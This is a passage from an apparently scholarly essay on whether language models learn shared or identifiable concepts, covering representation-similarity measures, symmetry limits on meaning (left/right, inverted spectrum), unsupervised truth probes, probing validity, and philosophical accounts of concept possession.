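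*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but also points out that similarity depends on the inputs used for the comparison as well as on the models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) dispute how earlier studies measured similarity between models. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how well the similarities between pairs of inputs in one model agree with those in the other. Another counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Such scores can be high by chance, especially for larger models. Many studies also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which rises by chance as more layers are compared. To estimate the chance level, Gröger and colleagues shuffled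 the inputs so that the two models' vectors no longer corresponded.

According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the growth with model size in CKA and two other global measures, but the growth in shared neighbours remained. This suggests that larger models become more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between them. The same paper adds that the contrast is hard to interpret because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they are local or global.

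The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) uses dozens of pretrained language and vision models to show that correcting the highest score over many layers can be enough to remove a trend in CKA. It concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

Untrained networks provide another control. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA similarity of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between randomly initialised ones. Training had therefore made the models less similar by this measure, and much of the similarity must have come from their shared architecture. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even genuine convergence would show only that models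 trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

### Similarity scores and the theorems

Even an undisputed trend in these scores would not confirm the identifiability theorems, because the scores don't measure what the theorems predict. Two models that satisfy the exact theorem can have a very low CKA. Suppose the 768 coordinates of one model's context vectors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a second model multiplies one coordinate by 100 and divides the same coordinate of its token vectors by 100. The models make identical predictions, but their CKA is 0.04.

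Nearest neighbours can change too. If three texts have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is the nearest neighbour of the first. Tripling the first coordinate makes the third text the nearest. So the theorem does not imply a high CKA or shared neighbours. When trained models share neighbours, something other than equal predictions must explain it.

Measures based on the best linear map are closer to the theorem's claim, but a linear map can fit too easily. With 500 texts and 768 coordinates, it can match almost any two sets of vectors perfectly, even if one is random. The map therefore has to work on texts that weren't used to fit it. Even then, a good fit could come from the architecture, as the results from untrained models show for CKA.

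The theorem also assumes that two models make the same predictions. If their predictions differ, the theorem allows any degree of similarity between their vectors, so measurements on such models cannot confirm or refute it. Experiments can establish whether trained models are close enough to its premises for the conclusion to hold approximately. A suitable experiment would train many models with the same architecture and measure, for each pair, how far apart their predictions are, with unlikely tokens included, and how well a linear map carries one model's vectors to the other's on new texts. If the linear fit improved as the predictions became more similar, and untrained pairs fitted much less well, the similarity in predictions would be a plausible cause of the similarity in vectors. Nielsen and colleagues found a relation of this kind in their small classifiers.

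### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Marconato and colleagues assume that models are trained by next-token prediction. This is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, but before deploying a model, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole responses and receives a reward for good ones.

The theorem about pairs of models doesn't depend on how they were trained, so it still applies to two models trained on reward if they make the same predictions. But training on reward alone does little to make their predictions match. If every correct answer to "What is 2 + 2?" earns the same reward, a model that always replies "4" and one that always replies "The answer is 4" do equally well, although their next-token probabilities are completely different.

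Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from that model, the best distribution is the pretrained probability of each response multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to one. This optimum is unique, but it depends on the pretrained model and the reward. Two developers who start from different models or reward different behaviour therefore aim for different distributions, even if they pretrained on the same text.

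The change of objective matters more for recovering concepts. Liu and colleagues' log-posterior formula requires the model's predictions to match the process that generated the text. On a web page, a question might be followed by another question, an insult or an advertisement. A model trained to answer questions gives these continuations much less probability than the original process does, so its context vectors no longer have to encode the posterior of a reader guessing what the writer will say next.

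## Concepts with symmetric roles in text

Even a model that matched the source of the text perfectly could learn only what the text gives evidence about, and for some pairs of concepts, the text may give no evidence of which is which. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin a million times and records only whether each toss matched the one before. The record fits two sequences, one starting with heads and the other with tails, with every toss reversed between them. Both are equally likely, so a reader has a 50% chance of guessing the right one. Another million tosses recorded the same way wouldn't improve that chance, but seeing the result of any one toss would let the reader work out the whole sequence.

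### Why more text does not help

Let s be a situation, meaning everything that affects what people write, and let σ be a swap that pairs s with a different situation σ(s). In the coin example, σ exchanges heads and tails throughout. Suppose that the two situations are equally probable and give every text the same probability:

p(σ(s)) = p(s) and p(x | σ(s)) = p(x | s) for every text x.

By Bayes' rule, their posteriors are then equal too:

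p(σ(s) | x) = p(x | σ(s)) p(σ(s)) / p(x) = p(x | s) p(s) / p(x) = p(s | x).

A learner's answer depends only on the text and perhaps on random numbers, so it gives each answer with the same probability in both situations. If it answers "s" with probability r, it is right with probability r in situation s and at most 1 − r in situation σ(s), so its average success rate across the two is at most 50%. Collecting more text doesn't raise this limit, since x can be an entire corpus. The limit also applies to every context vector f(x), because a network computes it from the text. If the two situations have unequal prior probabilities, the text doesn't change the odds between them.

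The argument needs an exact symmetry. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the reader knows this, the two sequences are no longer equally probable. When a record divides 100 tosses into groups of 60 and 40, the odds are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, that the larger group is heads. More data then helps a lot in telling heads from tails, so whether more text would help identify real concepts depends largely on whether their roles are exactly symmetric.

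### Exchangeable words and mirrored worlds

What people write depends on the world and on what they mean by their words, so a situation includes both. Suppose a community writes a corpus about blocks with randomly chosen colours, and exchanging "yellow" and "green" throughout any text gives an equally probable text. A second community could use "yellow" for green things and "green" for yellow ones. Given the same blocks, it would write what the first community would, but with the two words exchanged. Because exchanged texts are equally probable, both communities produce every text with the same probability, and a reader can't tell from the corpus which community wrote it.

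In *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, Akyürek and Andreas (2022) study a related symmetry in data that combine questions with pictures. A picture paired with a question about yellow blocks and its correct answer remains a correct example if yellow and green are swapped in both the text and the picture. Changing green to yellow without also changing yellow to green can make the answer wrong, for instance because a picture with one yellow block now has two. They prove that such swaps always preserve correctness if an example's correctness depends only on the types of its symbols and on which symbols are equivalent in meaning. They use the swaps to create extra training data.

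That result concerns which examples are correct, whereas the symmetry argument also requires each text to have the same probability after the two words are exchanged. "Yellow" and "green" don't meet this requirement in ordinary English, where grass is green and people are green with envy. "Left" and "right" don't meet it either, because "right" also means "correct", "left" is the past tense of "leave", and most people are right-handed, so anyone could detect the exchange by counting words.

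But "left" and "right" may have a different symmetry, in which the world changes and the text stays the same. In a mirror image of our world, hearts are on the right side of the body. A mirrored speaker who points to the side their heart is on says "left", as the original speaker does. The table shows the combinations of world and meaning of "left".

| World | Side that people call "left" | What they write |
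|---|---|---|
| Ours | Left | "The heart is on the left" |
| Ours | Right | "The heart is on the right" |
| Mirrored | Left | "The heart is on the right" |
| Mirrored | Right | "The heart is on the left" |

Our texts rule out the second and third rows, but they don't rule out both changes together, because the changes cancel out, much as a matrix applied to the context vectors cancels its inverse applied to the token vectors. Descriptions of shapes don't rule out this combination either. The sentence "The letter b has its bowl to the right of its stem" is equally correct in the mirrored world, because the letters are mirrored too.

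The corpus would be the same if "left" and "right" swapped meanings, so counting words cannot distinguish the two cases. A model can learn that "right" is the side of the hand most people write with, that it is the opposite of "left", and that turning right twice reverses one's direction, but these facts do not determine which side of space "right" refers to.

### Hands, distant planets and colours

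Immanuel Kant discussed the underlying geometry in a 1768 essay. A left hand and a right hand can match in every length and angle, yet neither fits the other's glove. Kant called such objects incongruent counterparts. Since the relations among the parts are the same in both hands, he concluded that the difference depends on how each hand relates to space as a whole. In coordinates, a mirror changes (x, y, z) to (−x, y, z), which preserves the distance between any two points. A text that gives every distance within a hand therefore describes both hands equally well. To distinguish them, the writer needs a word such as "left", and the reader has to know which side that is.

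In *The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964), Martin Gardner asked how we could explain "left" to the inhabitants of a distant planet using only signals, if there were no asymmetric object that both they and we could observe. He called this the Ozma problem, after a project that had listened for radio signals from other stars. Until the 1950s, most physicists assumed that the laws of nature were the same for a process and its mirror image, in which case no experiment could have helped us explain the word.

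In 1957, Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues showed that this assumption, known as parity, fails for radioactive decay. They lined up the spins of cobalt-60 nuclei in a magnetic field and found that more electrons came out at one end than at the other. An observer facing the nuclei from the end with more electrons would see them spinning clockwise. We could therefore tell the distant physicists to repeat the experiment and call the direction of spin they see from that end "clockwise", which also gives them "right" and "left". (If their planet were made of antimatter, they would get the opposite result, but a further asymmetry discovered in 1964 could tell them which kind of matter they have.)

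Parity violation makes the mirrored world less probable than ours, because the mirrored world breaks a law of nature. But the recipients have to do the experiment themselves. If they only read about it, they still can't tell which direction "clockwise" means, since physicists in a mirrored world with mirrored laws would publish the same report. A model trained only on text is in the same position. Parity violation would help the model only if it already represented the direction of the decay in some form that didn't rely on words like "clockwise".

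Colours are a harder case for defenders of symmetry. John Locke wondered in 1690 whether a violet might produce in one person's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. The two people would call the same flowers by the same names, so their words wouldn't reveal the difference. Philosophers usually call this the inverted spectrum.

One reply, which C. L. Hardin developed in *Color for Philosophers* (1988), is that the relations among colours are not symmetric. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and dark blue still looks blue, whereas dark yellow looks brown or olive. Someone whose experiences of yellow and blue were exchanged should therefore judge some similarities differently. Because people write about such judgements, the exchange would change the probabilities of some texts, and the symmetry argument wouldn't apply. This reply excludes only exchanges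 that alter the relations, and it leaves open whether a unique pattern of relations would settle what the words refer to.

### Finding "true" without labels

"True" and "false" create a similar problem for a method that searches for them inside a network. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out which statements a language model represents as true without telling the method any answers. Their method is called contrast-consistent search (CCS). For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one statement that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and take the network's internal vector for each. They subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors, and likewise for "No", to remove the effect of the answer word itself. A linear probe then turns the two vectors into probabilities p⁺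 and p⁻ that the statements are true. Training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second term penalises the probe for giving both statements a probability of one half.

Exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that answers every question correctly has the same loss as one that answers every question incorrectly. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't determine which side means "Yes". They label the sides both ways and report the higher accuracy. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. Reporting the higher accuracy gives CCS a small advantage. On a test set of 400 questions, random guesses scored this way would average about 52%.

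An appendix to the paper suggests a way to identify the true side without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so the true side is the one where the probe puts the "or" statement, and the false side is where it puts the "and" statement.

This works because the researcher already knows which word means "and". Swapping "true" and "false" in the truth table for "and" gives the truth table for "or". Someone who interprets every simple statement as its negation and also swaps "and" with "or" therefore never encounters a contradiction. Under this interpretation, though, people nearly always assert falsehoods. Logical consistency alone doesn't rule that out, so excluding the interpretation requires an assumption about how people use statements.

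Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can also achieve the lowest possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse otherwise. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question. The same is true of all 2ⁿ ways of assigning yes or no to n questions, although a linear probe may be unable to produce most of them.

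Their experiments show that probes find such properties. They asked the language model Chinchilla to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews no better than chance, and many CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. In a third experiment, the task was to sort texts by topic, and the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. Nearly half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion about the texts on companies, the topic where her opinion differed from the correct answer.

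Simpler methods that don't use the consistency loss, such as finding the direction of greatest variation, gave similar results. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the vectors. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives a similar explanation. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, the answer word, but the next most prominent may not be knowledge.

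Additional constraints could exclude features like "Banana", but they would help identify "true" only if swapping true and false violated them. Even then, Alice's opinions would be hard to exclude, because they can be as consistent as the facts.

### Matching concepts without paired examples

If most concepts had symmetric roles, no one could match the concepts in one system to those in another using only the relations within each system. Suppose the word vectors for "cat" and "dog" are 1 apart, those for "dog" and "whale" are 2 apart, and those for "cat" and "whale" are 3 apart. If image vectors for the same animals have the same distances, only one pairing of words with images preserves them. But if the whale is equally far from the other two, swapping the cat and the dog preserves every distance, so the pairing is ambiguous. Likewise, one perfectly regular circle of months could match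 another in 24 ways.

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) measured how much information such relations contain. They built one set of vectors from a large text corpus, one from the objects that appear together in about nine million images, and one from the sounds that occur together in about two million audio clips. For any pairing of the concepts in two sets, they calculated how well the similarities between concepts in one set correlated with those in the other. They tested whether pairings with more correct matches had higher correlations.

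They did, especially when there were many concepts. The table gives the correlation between a pairing's accuracy and its score when text is matched with images.

| Number of concepts | Correlation between accuracy and score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Two concepts have only one similarity between them, and swapping the concepts doesn't change it. As more concepts are added, each one has a more distinctive pattern of similarities to the others. In systems with few concepts, wrong pairings often score higher than the correct one. Using text, images and sounds together reduced this problem, as did choosing words that children learn early.

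Errors that swap similar concepts are harder to detect. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by an average of 0.16%, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups. The relations among similar concepts are therefore closer to symmetric, and a little noise could hide the remaining difference.

Roads and Love show that the information exists, but don't offer a way to find the best of the enormous number of possible pairings. Most of their image and sound vectors also came from data that people or machines had already labelled, so the systems already shared the same categories. Roads and Love also got relatively good results with vectors computed directly from pixels, but those images had been sorted into named classes.

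Colour similarities test the reply to the inverted spectrum more directly. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared ratings of how different 93 colours are from each other. The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from the six-character hexadecimal codes that specify colours on web pages.

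If D contains the differences in one set of ratings and D′ those in another, the method looks for weights Γᵢₖ that match colour i in the first set with colour k in the second. It minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l.

The method finds the match without using the colours' names or codes, which the researchers use only afterwards to count how many colours it matched correctly. The next table compares other sets of ratings or distances with the ratings by people with typical colour vision. RGB and LAB are standard colour coordinate systems, and LAB is designed to reflect perceived differences.

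| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation of the differences | Colours matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Random guessing would match about one colour correctly. If exchanging some colours left the typical ratings unchanged, matches with and without the exchange would fit equally well, and the method could not identify the correct one. The 85 correct matches with GPT-4 are therefore good evidence that the relations among colours are asymmetric, at least in averaged ratings.

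They are weaker evidence that a model can learn those relations from text. GPT-4 may have learned from images as well, and the codes specified the amount of red, green and blue in each colour. The failure with RGB suggests that GPT-4 did more than compute distances from the codes. The failures don't show that the other structures are symmetric, because a match can also fail if the structures differ or the algorithm stops at a poor solution. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 500 times to make a poor solution less likely, but this didn't guarantee that they would find the best match.

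*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) uses the same idea to match the vectors of image models with those of language models. Finding the permutation that best preserves the pairwise relations is a quadratic assignment problem, which is hard to solve because how well each match preserves the relations depends on all the other matches. Ten concepts allow 3,628,800 permutations, and 93 allow about 10¹⁴⁴. The paper introduces an efficient approximate solver and reports that permutations tend to be accurate when they preserve the relations well.

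*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) presents a method for translating between the vectors of different text-embedding models without any pairs of vectors for the same text. In the best cases, translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct ones, and the method correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors. Since both sets of vectors came from text, this shows that the relations among texts are distinctive, but doesn't connect those relations to anything outside text.

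These successes are consistent with the case of left and right, because matching can work if both systems contain the same asymmetric facts. Text alone contains no pictures, but a system that learned from text that the heart is on the left could use unlabelled pictures to find out which side that is, provided it could recognise a heart.

### Missing context is a different limit

A reader may also fail to recover a meaning because the writer left something out. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, study how well any system could recover what a speaker meant from the utterance alone. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance, and C the context, which includes the surroundings, the people involved and the earlier conversation. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H, which is one bit for two equally likely meanings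 and three bits for eight. The uncertainty about the meaning given the utterance has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first part remains even for a listener who knows the context, and the second is what the context would resolve. Let a be the probability that a decoder recovers the meaning from some representation of the utterance. If there are |M| possible meanings, then

a ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(a)] / log₂(|M| − 1),

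where H₂(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard bound on the success of guessing given the remaining uncertainty. A representation computed from the utterance can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does, so the bound holds for every network, however much text it has learned from.

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the bound on artificial languages with ten meanings and ten contexts, where some utterances always have the same meaning and others can have any of the ten, depending on the context. If 40% of what people say is of the first kind, a decoder that sees only the utterance can be right at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46% of the time. The entropy bound is about 66%, which is correct but loose because the bound depends only on the average uncertainty and not on how that uncertainty is distributed.

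The next test used Mandarin, whose speakers can omit a pronoun if the context makes it clear. "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" The data were 904,996 lines of television subtitles, each containing or implying one of twelve pronouns. The speaker had dropped the pronoun in 20.3% of them. Always choosing the pronoun in the line, or "I" if there was none, gave an accuracy of 85%. Decoders trained on the vectors of six models, three of which had also learned from images, did little better. All remained below the calculated ceiling, which the paper gives as 93% in one place and 94% in another.

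That ceiling is probably not a strict limit for these models. The paper counts 13 possible forms, one for each pronoun and one for a dropped pronoun. If the estimate uses only these forms, it ignores the other words in the line, which could give clues about the missing pronoun. A model that uses the full line could then in principle exceed the ceiling.

For colours, Cheng and Cotterell used a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured chips and a listener tries to pick it out. Using 38,975 successful rounds, they trained decoders to estimate the chip's colour from the description alone. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour in a colour space with coordinates from 0 to 1. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and all six models scored below it.

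The theorem behind this second ceiling has a gap. It divides the colour space into regions around points at least 2ε apart, where ε is the permitted error, and assumes that any estimate within ε of the truth identifies the correct region, which can be false near a boundary. For example, suppose the space runs from 0 to 2, with ε = 0.5 and regions around 0, 1 and 2. The true value is either 0.49 or 0.51, with equal probability, and the utterance doesn't indicate which. An estimate of 0.5 is then within ε of the truth 100% of the time, but because the two values are in different regions, the theorem gives a ceiling of about 77%. The 70% ceiling in the colour experiment is therefore an estimate rather than a proven limit.

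The first theorem doesn't have this problem, and it shows how missing context differs from symmetry. Suppose there are eight equally likely meanings, and the utterance leaves an average of one bit of uncertainty about which one is meant.

| What the utterance leaves open | Best possible success |
|---|---|
| One meaning has a probability of about 0.86, and the other seven share the rest equally | 86% |
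| Two-thirds of utterances are clear, and the rest give no clue among the eight meanings | 71% |
| Two meanings are always equally likely, and the other six are ruled out | 50% |

The entropy bound allows a decoder accuracy of up to 86% in all three cases. An exact two-way symmetry limits accuracy to 50%, the lowest the best decoder can have when one bit is unresolved on average. Measuring the unresolved entropy therefore doesn't show whether a symmetry exists.

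Additional text can also recover much of the missing context, but it can't resolve a symmetry. Cheng and Cotterell's model counts the earlier conversation as context, but a language model usually reads that conversation. If the previous line of dialogue was "My breath smells of garlic", the speaker who then asks about chewing gum probably means "you". An experiment could measure how much longer passages help by adding the earlier lines one at a time. If accuracy in choosing between two meanings stayed at 50% however many lines were added, that would suggest a symmetry, though it could also mean that the dialogue never mentioned the relevant fact. In the mirrored world, no dialogue could mention it, because its inhabitants write only sentences that we would write too.

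## Whether a decodable concept is a concept the network possesses

An exact symmetry would prevent any network from learning which of two concepts is which. Most concepts have no such symmetry, and a text usually contains plenty of evidence about, for example, whether it is in French. When a linear probe reads such a concept from a network's vectors, it is tempting to conclude that the network has the concept. The argument has three steps:

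1. A probe reads the concept from the network's vectors.
2. What the probe reads, the network represents.
3. What the network represents, it possesses as a concept.

Park and colleagues found a direction in LLaMA-2 that separates French passages from Spanish ones. A passage's language is a property of the text itself, so this example does not address the harder question of whether a network trained only on text can represent anything outside text.

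### What a successful probe shows

A probe learns from labelled examples, so John Hewitt's post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* raises the question of whether a successful probe has interpreted the representation or merely learned the task. He and Percy Liang had proposed a test for this in 2019, called a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A network can't have encoded tags that researchers invented after its training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

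| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Large nonlinear network | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The larger probe is more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network because it can do nearly as well on meaningless tags. Hewitt and Liang found that probes of ELMo, an early language model, were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but substantially more selective on the second.

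A control task needs items that recur, as words do but whole passages don't. A control task for French would therefore have to attach random labels to something else, such as each passage's first word. This worry applies less to the LLaMA-2 direction, because Park and colleagues computed it from pairs of French and Spanish words and trained no probe on the passages.

Networks with random weights provide another baseline. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that probes on such networks did very well at syntactic tasks when they had many labelled examples, but not when they had few. A random network scrambles a text but rarely gives two different texts the same vector, so a probe with enough examples can still learn to detect which words are present. Since French passages are full of "le" and "et", a probe could detect French in an untrained network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes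 that a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network and its training data.

Neither baseline detects confounded labels. Suppose a network's first coordinate is 1 for French passages and −1 for English ones, and its second is 2 for passages about France and −2 for passages about England. If all the French training passages are about France and all the English ones are about England, the maximum-margin probe for language has weights proportional to (1, 2). It will be perfectly accurate on new passages from the same sources. But a French passage about London has the vector (1, −2) and a score of 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies it as English. Kumar et al. (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe is likely to use other features even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy.

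### From information to representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

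Probing tests whether a network's activations carry information about a concept. If half of all texts are French, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether a given text is French. A probe that predicts this with an average log-loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it. Random networks can pass this test too, so whether a network possesses a concept has to depend more on whether it uses the information.

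To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding proposes an intervention called "ablate". It changes the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while leaving everything else as it was. If the network's performance then gets worse, it was using the information. In one experiment of this kind, Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects (cited in Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). For French, researchers could move every text to the average position along the direction and check whether the network still continues French texts in French. If it does, it may not use the direction, or it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. If it doesn't, they still need to check that the edit didn't change anything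 else. In the London example, an edit along the probe's weights would change the topic as well as the language.

Millière and Buckner suggest testing for misrepresentation by examining the network's mistakes. When a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, for example, researchers can check whether a probe decodes "plural" from its activations, then shift the activations towards "singular" and see whether the verb changes. Giulianelli and colleagues did something similar with a recurrent network in 2018. They used probes to find where information about number became corrupted in sentences that the network got wrong, and greatly improved the network's accuracy by using the probes to adjust its state.

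Such experiments require deciding first what the state is supposed to indicate. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. The state could mean "fly" and be wrong about bees, or it could mean "fly or bee" and be right about both. A French direction that also responds to Occitan, a related language, poses the same problem. Many philosophers settle what a state means by appealing to its function, which in a trained network depends on what training selected the state for. But next-token training rewards better predictions, and treating Occitan as French may improve them, so function may not settle whether the response to Occitan is an error.

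Posteriors also complicate the notion of error, because a network can favour the wrong language without malfunctioning. If nine in ten texts with a certain opening are French, the best estimate after that opening is a 0.9 probability of French, even for a text that turns out to be English. Harding notes that theories of representation disagree about whether such misleading circumstances produce misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Millière and Buckner reply in effect that without the capacity for error, nothing distinguishes a representation from a mere causal effect, such as a tree ring.

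A state can also satisfy all three criteria when researchers have mislabeled what it represents. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that a match between a network's states and some structure may be a coincidence, or a side effect of a match with another structure that explains the network's success. For example, the French direction might track the language of the text so far or the language of the next word. Tests on ordinary passages wouldn't reveal which one the network uses, because the two languages are usually the same. They differ when an English prompt ends with a request for a French translation.

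### Why causal tests need restrictions

Harding's account limits which probes are plausible, for example by requiring them to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens to causal tests without such a limit.

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about how a network computes its output. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network first determines the language of a text and then chooses between "et" and "and". The researcher runs the network on an English text and a French one, replaces the part of the English text's activations that supposedly encodes language with the corresponding part from the French text, and runs the remaining layers. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from "and" to "et". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such predictions that come true.

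The part that encodes language can be a set of coordinates computed from the activations, rather than a set of neurons. An invertible function called the alignment map computes these coordinates. The researcher swaps some of them and then applies the inverse function to return to the original coordinates. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has enough neurons, suitably ordered, to match the algorithm's variables.

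The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose we label each text's activations with two coordinates, its language and an identification number. Swapping the language creates a combination, such as "French, text 57", that no real text produced. The alignment map can send this combination to any unused point in the activation space, including one from which the later layers output "et". Since it can do this for every such combination, the intervention always succeeds. The map performs the algorithm, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the network does.

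Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. In one task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should answer "Juana". The algorithm determines which name is repeated and outputs the other. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. They also matched it to models of 31 and 70 million parameters that never learned the task, although less accurately after full training. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

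That contrast suggests linear maps are more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may have learned part of the task. Testing on new cases helps, since the learned nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

Identifiability partly justifies using linear maps at the final layer, because two models that make the same predictions have linearly related vectors there. But these experiments used orthogonal maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations. The angles between final-layer vectors can differ between two models that make the same predictions, so a search limited to such maps could succeed in one model and fail in the other.

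### Four accounts of possessing a concept

Even if the French direction passes all of these tests, with linear maps and new texts, whether the network has the concept of French depends on what having a concept involves.

On one simple view, possessing a concept involves being able to tell instances from non-instances. H. H. Price defended a similar view in *Thinking and Experience* (1953), which treats concepts as capacities for recognition. On this account, the third step is nearly automatic. A network that continues French texts in French and Spanish texts in Spanish can discriminate between them, and success on harder cases, such as Occitan or French written without accents, would be further evidence. But a short program that counts letter combinations can also recognise French. Donald Davidson objected that if discrimination were enough, we would have to attribute concepts to butterflies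 and olive trees.

Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), ties having a concept to making certain inferences. To have the concept of conjunction, a thinker must find it compelling to move from "p" and "q" to "p and q", and back again, without deriving these steps from anything else. There is no agreed list of such inferences for "French", but it might include the step from "this letter is in French" to "this letter is not in German". Evidence that a model has the concept, beyond decodability, would be that moving a text's activations towards French changes both the language of the next word and the model's answers to questions about the text, such as who could read it.

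Recent evidence about inference mostly concerns logic. Millière and Buckner describe work from 2025 that found a circuit for syllogisms in language models. The circuit operates regardless of the subject matter, but what the model has learned about the world can override it. Human reasoners show a similar bias towards believable conclusions, so the override doesn't disqualify the models. The circuit suggests that they have some of the abilities Peacocke's account requires for logical concepts. It provides little evidence about French, and none about whether a model finds an inference compelling in Peacocke's sense.

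Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, having a concept means being able to combine it with every suitable idea one has. For example, someone who can think that a letter is in French and that a song is in German must also be able to think that the letter is in German and that the song is in French.

In the French example, the direction separates French texts from other texts. This isn't enough to show that the model has the concept of French, because a person with that concept can also think in English that a letter is in French. If the direction corresponds to the concept, it should also play a role when the model reads the English sentence "Marie's letter is in French, and Otto's is in German". It should be possible to swap the two languages between the letters by editing the activations, and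 the same edit should work for songs, recipes and road signs.

Millière and Buckner describe a mechanism, found in 2023, by which language models attach attributes to the right entities by adding special vectors to both. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found components for smallness and oppositeness that the three languages shared, and other components specific to each language. By replacing components, they could separately change the word, the relation or the language of the answer. This is recombination of the kind Evans had in mind, but the language they changed was that of the model's answer, and they didn't test whether the model could think that a particular thing is in French.

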